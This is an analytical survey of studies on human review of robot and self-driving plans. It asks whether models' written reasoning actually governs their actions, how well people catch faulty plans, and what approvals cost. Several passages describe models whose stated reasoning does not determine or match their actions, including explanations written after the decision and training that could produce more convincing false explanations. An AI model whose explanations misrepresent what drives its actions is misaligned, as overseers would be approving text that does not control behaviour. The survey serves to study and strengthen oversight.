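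*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real drives and found much weaker effects. Reversing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path only 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. When the text announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. The end of a path is a crude measure, because a car can steer around a truck and return to its lane. Still, another model, AutoVLA, went in the stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same recordings.

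AutoVLA was less faithful than that score suggests. Deleting its text changed the path more than twice as much as reversing the decision in it, so having some text seemed to matter more than its content.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. The new text never mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always follow the new text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found a more extreme mismatch, with texts calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration leading to nearly identical paths whenever the model had camera images or a record of its recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the reasoning made little difference to driving scores, and suggests that the reasoning is a by-product of training.

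In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Li Auto found a model that depended heavily on its written reasoning when choosing a direction. Its score fell from 72% to 12% when they inserted wrong reasoning, and to 17% when they reversed only the direction words. When the same model had to draw a path, wrong reasoning raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. It seems that text can determine whether a model chooses left or right but have little effect on the details of the route.

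Lin and colleagues regard this dependence as a weakness, since bad reasoning then leads to bad decisions. They recommend reversing the order, so that the model decides first and explains afterwards:

*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*a* | *o*) × *p*(*z* | *a*, *o*)

The direction score rose to 74.5%. In a separate test on simulated tabletop tasks, a robot policy succeeded 69.2% of the time when it explained afterwards, 67.1% when it reasoned first and 62.0% when it was trained without reasoning. A developer could reasonably prefer the policy that explains afterwards, since it performs slightly better and still produces text for the user. But that policy writes its text after choosing an action, so editing the text can't change the action, and the user could see exactly the same thing on a screen with either design.

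### Rewarding consistent reasoning

To test whether better driving goes with better reasoning, Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results. An annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often predicted a better path even when its reasoning had not improved or had become worse. The link between reasoning and driving was weak, but 200 samples split into several categories are too few to measure it precisely.

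They then built a critic called Pinocchio, a model that checks whether each step is consistent with the one before it, from the scene to its description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. It also checks the path directly against the justification, which catches cases where, for example, the text gives a pedestrian as a reason to slow down but the path speeds up. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the training examples, and its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases. Pinocchio gets about 87% of its judgments right on new examples.

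Foutter and colleagues trained a driving planner with different rewards and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from its training data:

| Training | All five links consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
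| Reward for an accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio made the reasoning more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors Pinocchio because Gemini both labelled its training data and judged the final results.

Foutter and colleagues also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images. The planner trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and reacted accordingly in only 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but on 66 scenes it means about five successes against three.

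A robot's stated reasoning can be consistent with its actions without determining them. Foutter and colleagues show that a policy whose actions depend on its reasoning would pass all five checks, but so can a policy that computes its actions directly from the images. Rewarding consistency could even produce more convincing false explanations. Reviewers would then lose a useful warning sign, because text that contradicts the robot's movement at least shows that something is wrong.

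### Why the results differ

Matching and dependence are separate properties, and the models that have one often lack the other:

| Model | Does the text match the action? | Does changing the text change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Usually (74–100%) | Yes, but scrambled words work as well |
| AutoVLA | Usually (66 of 74 moves to the left or right) | Somewhat, but deleting the text has a larger effect |
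| Alpamayo 1.5 | Often not (71 of 155 moves to the left or right) | Yes, though far less than blanking the cameras |
| DeepThinkVLA | Seldom (37.5% of gripper movements) | Strongly if the instruction is wrong, hardly if it is right |

How much the plan's text matters depends partly on the task. It matters most when the images and the instruction leave the goal open, as when ten jobs are possible at the same table, and least when the scene normally goes with only one job. This makes it harder to correct a household robot through its plan, because household routines produce many scenes of the second kind.

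Models also differ in how they turn text into action. Alpamayo's motion component can draw on the whole text, whereas ORION compresses its reasoning into a single planning signal. Manalu and colleagues had to leave out another model, OmniDrive, because its planning component doesn't receive the reasoning.

Training also affects how closely a robot's actions follow its plan. Alpamayo 1.5 had extra reinforcement learning to align its text and actions, and edits moved its path three to five times as much as they did for its predecessor, Alpamayo R1. Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger base model and more data, so the extra training may not account for the whole difference. DeepThinkVLA went through reinforcement learning with a similar aim and still often moved its gripper against its stated intention.

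The measures also have different baselines. Xie and colleagues' 0.6% is relative to random variation, while Manalu and colleagues' 19% is relative to blanked cameras, so a buyer can't use the two numbers to judge which robot is more faithful.

### A test for buyers and regulators

A buyer could ask for something simpler: change the plan and count how often the robot carries out the new one. For the table robot, the instruction could be "clear the table", with both a box and a tray available for the bowl. The test would go as follows:

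1. Let the robot write its plan, then insert the same text by hand and run it again with the same images and random numbers. The movement should not change. Nguyen and colleagues found exactly zero difference in all 24 of their checks of this kind.
2. Reword the plan without changing its meaning and measure how far the movement shifts. Manalu and colleagues subtract this shift from the effect of a real change, so that sensitivity to wording doesn't count as obedience.
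3. Change "box" to "tray" and count how often the bowl ends up on the tray.
4. Measure the success rate with unedited plans as well, to rule out a robot that follows its plan closely and still fails, like Xie and colleagues' 15% version.

Deleting a model's written reasoning to test whether it affects the model's actions can give misleading results. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that reasons about whether to intervene or hold back. Without its reasoning, the model intervened almost every time, largely because the missing text disrupted its usual format. The content of the reasoning had only a modest effect.

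The number of trials matters as much as their design. If a robot follows 20 changed plans out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would have to follow about 300 in a row. The trials should also include the buyer's own rooms and objects, and especially jobs that the robot normally does in one way, since it is most likely to ignore a change in those.

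Most buyers couldn't run this test alone, because it requires editing the text that passes from the planner to the executor, which a commercial robot may not allow. A regulator could require the manufacturer to provide access or have an independent laboratory do the test. A robot that decides first and explains afterwards would fail step 3 every time, and its manufacturer should not be allowed to advertise its text as a plan that people can approve.

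A robot that fails the test could still be safe to use if other software enforces the plan. The keep-in zones limited where AutoNav could drive, so it didn't need the rover drivers' reasons for a route. Similarly, a separate program could let the table robot's gripper open only above the box. This would keep the bowl off the floor, though it wouldn't make the robot follow a corrected plan.

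## Do people find the errors in a plan?

Even if a robot carries out every correction, a reviewer must first notice what to correct. The formula for what review saves includes this as *d*, the share of serious faults that the reviewer finds. The examples so far have mostly set *d* at one half. The few experiments that come close to measuring it suggest values from about one in eight to about two in three, depending on the fault.

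Other studies ask people how much in control they felt. This is easier to measure but can mislead. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents and separates perceived oversight (how well people think they are doing), behavioural oversight (what they do to check) and effective oversight (whether their checks can expose a defect). Participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not in a way that would have revealed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence. Similarly, someone could play the simulation of the table plan five times and watch both arms closely without thinking about what is in the cup.

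### More control, but no better results

The SHRIMP study mainly measured how people felt. Schroder and colleagues had 35 people, most with little experience of robots, plan the same kitchen job with three versions of the interface. They had up to ten minutes for each attempt. One version hid the plan, so people could only reword their request. Another showed the main steps, such as "pick and place", and the arm and object involved in each. The full version also let people open each step, play it separately and change its numbers.

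People rated their control at 3.50 out of 5 with the full version and 3.15 with the plan hidden. This is the "perceived autonomy" score, which measures the user's autonomy, not the robot's. People rated the robot's transparency at 4.77 out of 7 with the full version and 4.34 with the plan hidden. Seeing the main steps without being able to edit them had no significant effect on either rating. The full version also felt like more work than the version that showed only the main steps, with workload scores of 37.86 and 29.92. This difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three jobs.

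The extra control did not significantly change how many of each job's three parts (such as getting the bowl into the box) people completed. But they revised their plans almost twice as often with the full version as with the plan hidden (6.9 times against 3.7) and ran the simulation more often (7.6 times against 4.7).

All three versions included the simulation, so the study compares playback plus text with playback alone. A person who watches the bowl land beside the box can see that something is wrong without the text. With 35 people doing three subtasks each, the study could reveal only a fairly large difference, so it doesn't show that reading a plan is useless. People also have to correct the errors they notice, and some participants who had trouble placing an object kept rewording their request when changing one number would have been quicker.

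Ratings of an edited plan also don't measure the share of faults that people find. In the replanning experiment by Merlo and colleagues, one user was only partly satisfied with a plan that lacked two things needed to finish cleaning the tray. The experimenter judged the same plan against the user's request and rated it satisfactory, because the request hadn't mentioned either one.

### A plan view that some people ignored

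*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) measured the quality of the plans themselves. In its system, Polaris, the user specifies goals in order, such as a clean plate in the cupboard, and a conventional planner works out the actions. A plan view shows these actions over a map, and clicking on an action shows the expected state after it.

The 32 participants, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, had to get a robot to bring them a dirty cup and plate, wait while they washed the dishes, and then put the dishes away. It was easy to forget to make the robot wait until the dishes were on the drying rack, which is the same sort of error as the missing step for emptying the teacup.

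Of the 17 people with the plan view, 8 produced a correct or nearly correct plan, compared with 6 of the 15 without it. Plans made with the view would have left less work for a person to do, which was the only significant difference in plan quality. This modestly supports showing people the plan.

The differences among the 17 users were much larger. Eight used the view to check their work or fix errors, and their plans could achieve an average of 3.6 of the job's 4 objectives. Four ignored it or barely used it and averaged 0.75. Two relied on it heavily but couldn't fix what was wrong, and averaged 0.5. The role of the view was unclear for the other three. More capable people may have been more likely to use the view, so these averages don't show that it would help everyone who used it. The users had also made the errors themselves, and people may read a plan differently when software has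 written it.

### Right or wrong?

The most direct test is to show people plans and ask whether each one is correct. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, did this with 30 people recruited online, who earned a bonus for accurate answers. The plans were for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Each person judged two plans from each of four planners:

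| Planner | Correct plans | Judged correctly, out of 2 | When people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 100% | 1.76 | Before any feedback |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 1.52 | Before any feedback |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 50% | 1.76 | After reading whether the plan was right |
| GPT-4o with a revision | 50% | 1.38 | After the model had rewritten part of the plan |

The conventional planner made no errors, so someone who accepted every plan would score 2 with it and 1 with GPT-4o. The gap between the first two rows (p = 0.071) therefore can't show that people judge plans better when the planner is more often correct, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret it.

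The first row still gives a baseline acceptance rate of about 88% for correct plans. If people accepted GPT-4o's correct plans equally often, they must have rejected about 64% of its faulty ones to average 1.52. This is only a rough estimate of *d*, because people trusted GPT-4o less and so may have rejected more of its plans, both correct and faulty.

The improvement with explanations was significant, but each explanation told people whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Even then, about one verdict in eight was wrong. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand. A planner that could reliably write such explanations could use them to correct its plans before anyone saw them.

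The revision result is more worrying, although the drop from 1.52 to 1.38 could easily be chance. People chose one of two lines from which the model should rewrite the plan, then judged the new version. Chen and colleagues suggest that some people assumed the revision had fixed the problem and read it less critically. If so, reviewers may be most likely to miss an error just after they have asked for a change.

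### Steps that make sense for a person but not for a robot

The right arm's path through the cup shows that some errors are much easier to see in a simulation than in text. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) tested how much a simulation helps, using software that automatically builds one from a robot's scan of its surroundings. In the study, 93 people predicted whether plans would succeed, using a picture of the scene and either a video of the scan from several angles or a video of the plan running in the simulation.

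Two of the five plans ran to the end, and people had to work out whether the result was right (the "logic" questions). The other three broke down because the robot couldn't carry out a step (the "consistency" questions). In one of these, the robot picked up a mug and then tried to open the fridge. Most people could do that, but a robot with one arm has to open the fridge first. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that participants still pictured a person doing the job, even though they knew the robot had one arm.

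The simulation improved predictions by up to 18% on the consistency questions. The gain on the logic questions was smaller and not significant. Part of the larger gain probably came from error messages that the simulation can display when a step fails. All three consistency plans were failures, so people who simply became more pessimistic after watching the simulation would also have scored better.

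A more basic problem for supporters of human review is that software that can display an error message can also send it to the planner. In the same study, GPT-5 used feedback from the simulation and from an AI judge to revise its plans up to five times, and its success rate rose from 24% to 88%. The simulation therefore helped people most with errors that software could find on its own.

The planners also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as trying to pick up a bell pepper before opening the cooler. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that language models may learn this habit from human data. If so, planners will tend to make errors that people also find natural, and reviewers will miss more of them than if the errors were random.

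Playback also shows only what the simulation can draw. Slicing a vegetable in this simulation changes a text record but not the picture, so a viewer can't see whether the robot has cut the pepper.

### Plausible plans from an older model

The largest of these studies used no robots. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people work with a software assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights. GPT-3.5 wrote the plans, and the researchers chose three tasks with correct plans and three with flawed ones. The flaws were the model's own:

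- The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one main step, but the software carries out only one action per main step, so it never sold the dollars.
- The user wanted to pay off a credit card and gave only its last five digits. The plan had no step for looking up the full number.
- The user wanted a television repaired. The plan ended with a step that matched none of the available actions, and the software sent the booking request twice.

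About half of the participants could not edit the plans. In the three tasks with flawed plans, 79% to 97% of this group trusted that the plan could give a correct outcome. They trusted correct plans no more often than flawed ones, with the reported rates averaging 87% for both.

Some of this trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan could still work. Without human involvement, the credit-card task succeeded 78% of the time. The currency plan always failed unless somebody changed it, but 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it still trusted it.

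Read as plain English, though, the currency plan is correct, since it includes both buying euros and selling dollars, in the right order. Only someone who remembers a rule from the tutorial about how the software reads plans can see the fault. The mug and the fridge pose the same difficulty. Reviewers need to understand how the software executes a plan as well as the job itself, and a household that has just bought a robot won't know how the software works.

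When people could edit the currency plan, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing also damaged good plans. The alarm plan was correct from the start, and the task succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases when people couldn't edit it, compared with 75% to 82% when they could. The earlier formula leaves this out. If *h* is the share of correct plans that a reviewer spoils, and a new fault costs as much as an old one, the saving per plan is:

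*f* × *L* × (*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *h*)

When faults are rare, *h* matters a great deal. If one table plan in fifty is faulty and a reviewer finds half of the faults, spoiling 1% of the correct plans would cancel almost all of the benefit. The alarm figures imply an *h* of more than 10%, though this is probably higher than in normal use because giving people an editor in a study encourages them to use it. Reviewers who can only approve or reject a plan don't introduce new faults, so there is good reason to separate approval from editing.

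People helped more when they stepped in during execution, at least on one task. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The task succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when nobody stepped in, and 22% or 23% of the time when people could check each action. This supports correcting errors during execution, although most attempts still failed and there was no significant benefit across all six tasks. The software also waited for a click before each action, but a robot can't always pause for approval, for example when a cup is falling.

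GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would probably avoid all three flaws. The results about people may remain relevant for longer, because a better planner makes fewer errors but those that remain are likely to be harder to spot. One participant, who found the planning difficult, "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

### Which errors people can find

These results only roughly fit the three kinds of error in the table plan, because an expert can see some faults in the text that a beginner would miss.

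| Study | Errors | Where a person could first see them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Balls left in the wrong room, impossible moves | Text | People rejected roughly 64% of faulty plans |
| Porfirio and colleagues | Missing goals and conditions | Text | 8 of 17 plans correct or nearly so with the plan view, 6 of 15 without |
| He and colleagues, flawed plans | Steps that don't suit the software | Text, for someone who knows the software | People distrusted about 13% of flawed plans |
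| Gauthier and colleagues | Steps the robot can't perform | Text for an expert, simulation for others | Up to 18% better predictions with the simulation |
| Schroder and colleagues | Objects in the wrong place | Simulation | No significant difference in task success |
| He and colleagues, Japan trip | A wrong choice while following a correct plan | Execution | Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could step in |

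People seem to be best at finding errors that contradict something else on the screen. If the goal puts a ball in room 1 and the plan leaves it in room 4, a reviewer can compare the two line by line. Similarly, a reviewer has a decent chance of noticing that step 3 sends the bowl to the floor. But if a cup is full, that contradicts nothing in the plan, so reviewers have to supply the fact themselves.

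Errors are harder to find in longer plans. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which covers three studies of an agent that operates a computer, found that people missed small but consequential errors in wordy lists of the agent's steps. The table plan has more than twenty lines, most describing ordinary movements that nobody needs to check.

### Automation bias

Some reviewers miss errors because they don't understand the plan. Others could have found the errors but miss them because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

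*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software did not flag. A reviewer who approves sending the bowl to the floor because the planner proposed it makes an error of commission. Participants in the RoboCritics study who accepted fixes without reading them risked the same error. A reviewer who overlooks the full cup because every automatic check returned "OK" makes an error of omission. Automatic checks can therefore make the human review that follows less careful, and adding their detection rates will overstate what the two catch together.

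None of the planning studies above isolates automation bias, because they don't record what people would have decided without the software's plan. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software that helps pathologists, describes a cleaner measure. People make their own judgement before seeing the software's, and researchers count how often they switch from a correct judgement to a wrong suggestion. Researchers could similarly ask people to list what the table job requires, show them the plan, and count how many drop a correct point such as "empty the cup first".

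Asking reviewers what could go wrong before showing them the plan may also help in daily use. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before they see it. A reviewer who first looks at the table and asks what could go wrong may well think of the tea, while one who starts with a list of movements is more likely to check only those movements. This would take extra time, so it makes more sense before a surgical cut than every time a robot works at a table.

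Explanations are less dependable. They can make people rely too much on the software, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task unaided. A photograph marked with the spot where the robot will put the bowl is therefore probably more useful than a written justification of the plan, because anyone can compare the mark with the box.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, but no other psychological bias, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak requirement, since a provider could arguably meet it with a warning in the manual, without measuring how many faults overseers find.

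### Rare faults and repeated approvals

If one in fifty of a robot's table plans would spill the tea, a person who presses "Go" without reading them is right 98% of the time. At three plans a day, a faulty one appears about once every 17 days, so a reviewer who catches half of them finds about one a month. Finding faults so rarely, the reviewer would probably read less carefully by the third month than on the first day.

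Half of the plans in the currency-and-travel study and half of GPT-4o's ball-carrying plans were faulty, and four of the five plans in the PerceptTwin study failed. Participants therefore had good reason to stay alert, and two of the studies also paid them bonuses for accuracy. People may catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work with a good planner, where faults are far rarer.

The best recent evidence on repeated approvals comes from software agents, which often ask for permission before they run a command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users who keep approving such requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had gone through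 on automatic approval. Some users had turned on a setting that allows everything, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. Likewise, approving "close the gripper" means approving a force that the request doesn't state. These reports can't show how often approval works, because nobody files a report when a permission request prevents a mistake. They do show how people respond to too many requests.

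A restaurant robot that asks for one approval per table comes nowhere near hundreds of requests per session. If it planned one step at a time and asked for approval of each, it would reach 500 requests after 25 tables at twenty steps per table.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Suppose a company's robots produce 500 plans a day, ten of them faulty, and a tired reviewer who reads them all catches only one faulty plan. If software instead flags 25 plans, including eight of the faulty ones, and a fresh reviewer catches half of those eight, the company catches four. Reading all 500 would be better only if the reviewer could catch more than four of the ten. The numbers are invented, and the argument fails if the software flags plans poorly, but the example shows why requiring a person to approve every plan isn't automatically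 the cautious choice.

A company could measure *d* directly by planting known faults in ordinary plans and blocking the robot from carrying them out. It would need many faults, because if a reviewer finds 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Planting faults would also make them more common, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep reading.

### What beginners can't show about trained operators

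Participants in these experiments were mostly new to the system they used, and none used it for more than about an hour. Some of SHRIMP's users felt rushed in their first attempt, and success tended to rise in later ones. In the Polaris study, people who were more familiar with robots made better plans, with or without the plan view. Both results suggest that training would improve detection, but neither study followed anyone long enough to measure by how much.

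The type of experience a reviewer has matters. A study by He and colleagues found that people who had used language models more tended to trust the assistant more, but were no better at telling which plans to trust. Years of using chatbots probably won't teach someone that a one-armed robot must open the fridge first. The Mars engineers' experience with their rover is much more relevant, but even their detection rate is unmeasured, because nobody knows which faults they missed.

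Experience can also make people less careful. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's data on software agents suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking each action in advance to watching for trouble. That could be a sensible way to supervise a robot that clears tables, if the person stays in the room, but it would be a bad way for a surgeon to supervise a robot that is about to cut.

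## What review costs in time, attention and autonomy

Reviewing plans takes time and attention even when every plan turns out to be fine. The software needs time to write a plan that a person can read, and then the robot waits for an answer. The reviewer can't do other work while reading the plan. A household or company that insists on approval also can't use the robot for jobs that nobody can plan in advance.

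Reducing one of these costs can increase another. A more detailed plan, for example, may help a reviewer find errors, but SHRIMP's users found the most detailed version more work than a list of the main steps.

### Writing text before every movement

A language model needs a separate pass for each token it writes. A robot that bases its movements on written reasoning has to finish the text before it can move. Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps as internal numbers, and some models compute all of them in a single pass.

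Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, measured how much time written reasoning adds by training the same model design in several ways. On simulated LIBERO tasks, the version that wrote out its reasoning took 495 milliseconds to produce its next movements, compared with 147 milliseconds for the version without reasoning. The robot finished each set of movements in 250 milliseconds, so the version that wrote out its reasoning couldn't keep up.

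Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualCoT-VLA*, found a much larger gap, with more than three seconds for written reasoning. *MPCoT* (2026) and *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) add two further comparisons. The delays, in milliseconds, were:

| Study | No reasoning | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, tabletop tasks | 147 | – | 495 |
| Lu and colleagues, driving | 127 | – | 269 |
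| Zhong and colleagues | 76 | 83 | 3,179 |
| *MPCoT* | – | 38 | 135 |
| *Think Less, Act Early* | 92 | 144 | – |

Only the numbers within a row are comparable, because the models and the amount of text differ between studies.

Such delays add up when the robot writes often. The table robot from the earlier example predicts 480 chunks of movement in four minutes. If it stopped to write before each one, the delay Lu and colleagues measured would add almost three minutes to the job, and the delay in Zhong and colleagues' test would add 25 minutes. Writing one plan at the start would take a few seconds, so speed is a poor argument against a plan for the whole job, though it is a good one against text before every movement.

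Developers can also speed up planning while keeping the plan visible. Xie and colleagues' robot arms stood idle 71% of the time, mostly during planning. Switching to a planner that generates a whole waypoint in each pass cut planning time from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds.

### Why developers move reasoning out of text

Speed is only one of the reasons. Lu and colleagues trained a version that learned to write reasoning but chose its movements without using it. On a harder set of LIBERO tasks with altered conditions, it succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a version that used its text and 67.6% for one that never learned to reason. In simulated driving, the three versions scored 52.5%, 52.3% and 46.4%, in the same order. As in the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, most of the benefit came from learning to write the text, not from using it. However, Lu and colleagues tested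 robot tasks only in simulation, and Chen and colleagues' real robot succeeded less often without the text.

Like Physical Intelligence, some other developers see language as a bottleneck. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) points out that an instruction such as "first complete subtask 1, then subtask 2" covers many chunks of movement and gives little guidance on the next one. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that latent steps need far fewer tokens.

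With a latent model, a reviewer can't read or edit the reasoning, because it is a list of numbers. Zawalski and colleagues' robot labelled a hammer as a screwdriver, and in a latent model a mistake like that would be hidden from reviewers, checking software and accident investigators.

Some of what a robot's latent states contain may be recoverable as text. Zhong and colleagues train their model together with a small language model that turns the latent states back into sentences. The robot normally runs without the language model, but developers can attach it to inspect the states. In the example they show, the sentences correctly describe the progress so far, the positions of the objects and the next step. One good example doesn't show how often the translation leaves something out. Editing the sentences also wouldn't change what the robot does, because it acts on the latent states.

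*Think Less, Act Early* uses probes, small programs trained to read a particular kind of information from the latent states. The probes found information about geometry and task progress. A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, so it would not reveal that the robot had overlooked the tea unless somebody had thought to train it to detect full cups.

Another option is to write the text while the robot moves. In tasks that require memory, Lu and colleagues' robot starts moving and then writes down the current subtask for later use, which takes no extra time. When the robot had to press a button a set number of times, it succeeded in 74% of attempts with these notes and 8% with neither the notes nor training on reasoning. The note comes too late for anyone to review it before the movement it describes starts. But each movement in this test lasted at least seven seconds,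 so a person could in principle correct a miscount before the next press.

Nobody could review a new paragraph every half second, so losing the running text matters less to someone who wants to approve plans beforehand. The table robot could write one plan for approval and use latent reasoning for the movements, as long as other software made sure it kept to the plan.

### Plans that go out of date

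The scene can change while the robot waits for approval. Suppose guests move something that matters to the table plan once every ten minutes on average, at random moments. The chance that nothing has changed after *t* minutes is then e^(−*t*/10). This chance is 90% after a one-minute review and 61% by the end of the four-minute job that follows. If the owner is in a meeting and answers after 15 minutes, the chance that the plan is still correct when it is approved is only 22%.

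A faster reviewer would help only a little, because most of the changes happen while the robot is working. In a third of the jobs, something would change after the robot had started, and it would have to replan. Requiring a new approval might leave it standing over a half-cleared table until someone answered, while skipping approval would let it follow a plan the owner hadn't seen. A robot that replans every half second can't wait for approval each time.

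The surgical robot STAR asks for approval again only if the tissue has moved by more than 3 millimetres. Motional's letter to Senator Markey describes a driverless car that stops when it meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. It then checks its surroundings again just before carrying out the plan, and doesn't proceed if, for example, something has moved into its path. Motional gives no figures on how often this last check stops an approved plan.

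In an example from Waymo's letter, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed merging again, and the car did so. The agent in effect approved the move again for the new situation.

These checks work well for obstacles, which a car can detect, but they don't show when a plan has become unwanted. If a guest fills the bowl with dessert after the owner has approved the table plan, the checks would still pass because the bowl hasn't moved and the path to the box is clear. Storing the facts an approval depends on, such as "the bowl is empty", would help because the robot could ask again when one of them changes, but it would still need a way to notice the dessert.

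### Approving limits instead of steps

A person can re-approve plans less often by approving something that stays valid when the details change. The owner of the table robot could approve a goal, such as "cup and bowl in the box", and let the robot choose the order and the paths. The owner could also set limits: the gripper opens only above the box, cups stay upright, and the arm moves slowly near people. If a guest then moves the bowl, the robot can replan without asking.

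May Mobility's pre-approved driving behaviour works in this way, as did Perseverance's keep-in zones.

Limits can also prevent errors that a reviewer would miss. If the robot keeps every cup upright and moves it slowly, it is less likely to spill the tea on the way to the box, even if nobody noticed that the cup was full. But the owner no longer checks each plan, so the robot will carry out any mistake that the limits allow, such as clearing away a cup that someone was still using. Limits therefore suit routine jobs in which the possible damage is easy to describe beforehand.

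The range of permitted actions can grow as a robot improves. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but account for only about 6% now that its cars are better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total fell. Motional also says that reviewed plans can become training data, so a review has some value even when the plan was fine.

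### How many robots one reviewer can serve

Suppose each robot works for 60 seconds and then needs a 30-second review of its next plan. Each robot's cycle takes 90 seconds and occupies the reviewer for 30 of them, so one person can serve three robots. In general:

number of robots = (execution time + review time) ÷ review time = execution time ÷ review time + 1

For table robots with four minutes of movement and a one-minute review, the answer is five.

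Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. They added the time a robot can work unattended to the effort of instructing it, then divided the sum by that effort. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, later divided the robot's active time by the interaction time, which gives two in the example above instead of three. The later formula counts only the two robots moving at any moment, while the earlier one also counts the third, which is waiting for its review to finish.

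The formula assumes that the robots take turns perfectly. The reviewer can approve at most two plans a minute, so a fourth robot would add only waiting time. In practice, even with three robots, more than one will sometimes need the reviewer at the same time. If running and review times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times gives an average wait of 24 seconds before each review starts. On average, 1.6 of the three robots would be moving, so each would spend about 53% of its time working instead of 67%.

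Reading the plan is only part of the reviewer's work. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and entering a command. Choosing and recalling take longer as the fleet grows, so fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, tends to be lower than a test with one robot would suggest. It falls further if the reviewer doesn't trust the robot and stays to watch it after approving the plan.

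Longer plans would let each robot work for longer between reviews, but this doesn't help if a plan that is twice as long also takes twice as long to check. Olsen and Goodrich make a similar point about instructions in formal logic, which might let a robot work alone for a long time but take too much effort to write. They also warn that a robot needs attention less often if it drives more slowly, which raises its fan-out even though it gets no more done.

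Measured values vary enormously, mainly because people were doing different things:

- In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. The person had to spend about 43% of the time on the first robot and 60% on the second.
- In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person helped four robots plan how to reach objects in clutter. For 20 scenes, this could cut the person's time from as much as 100 minutes to 25, but planning took slightly longer and succeeded less often. The system waited for the person for 15 seconds on average.
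- *Reverse to Advance* (2026) recorded how long a person had to help a single robot during four tasks. In the most demanding one, handling a test tube, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. Ten such robots would take up 31% of one person's time, and ten doing the easiest task 8.5%. This is an estimate from one robot, and it doesn't show how long robots would wait if several needed help at once.

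The last of these suggests that one person could look after more than 30 robots, but only because the person helps when something goes wrong instead of approving plans.

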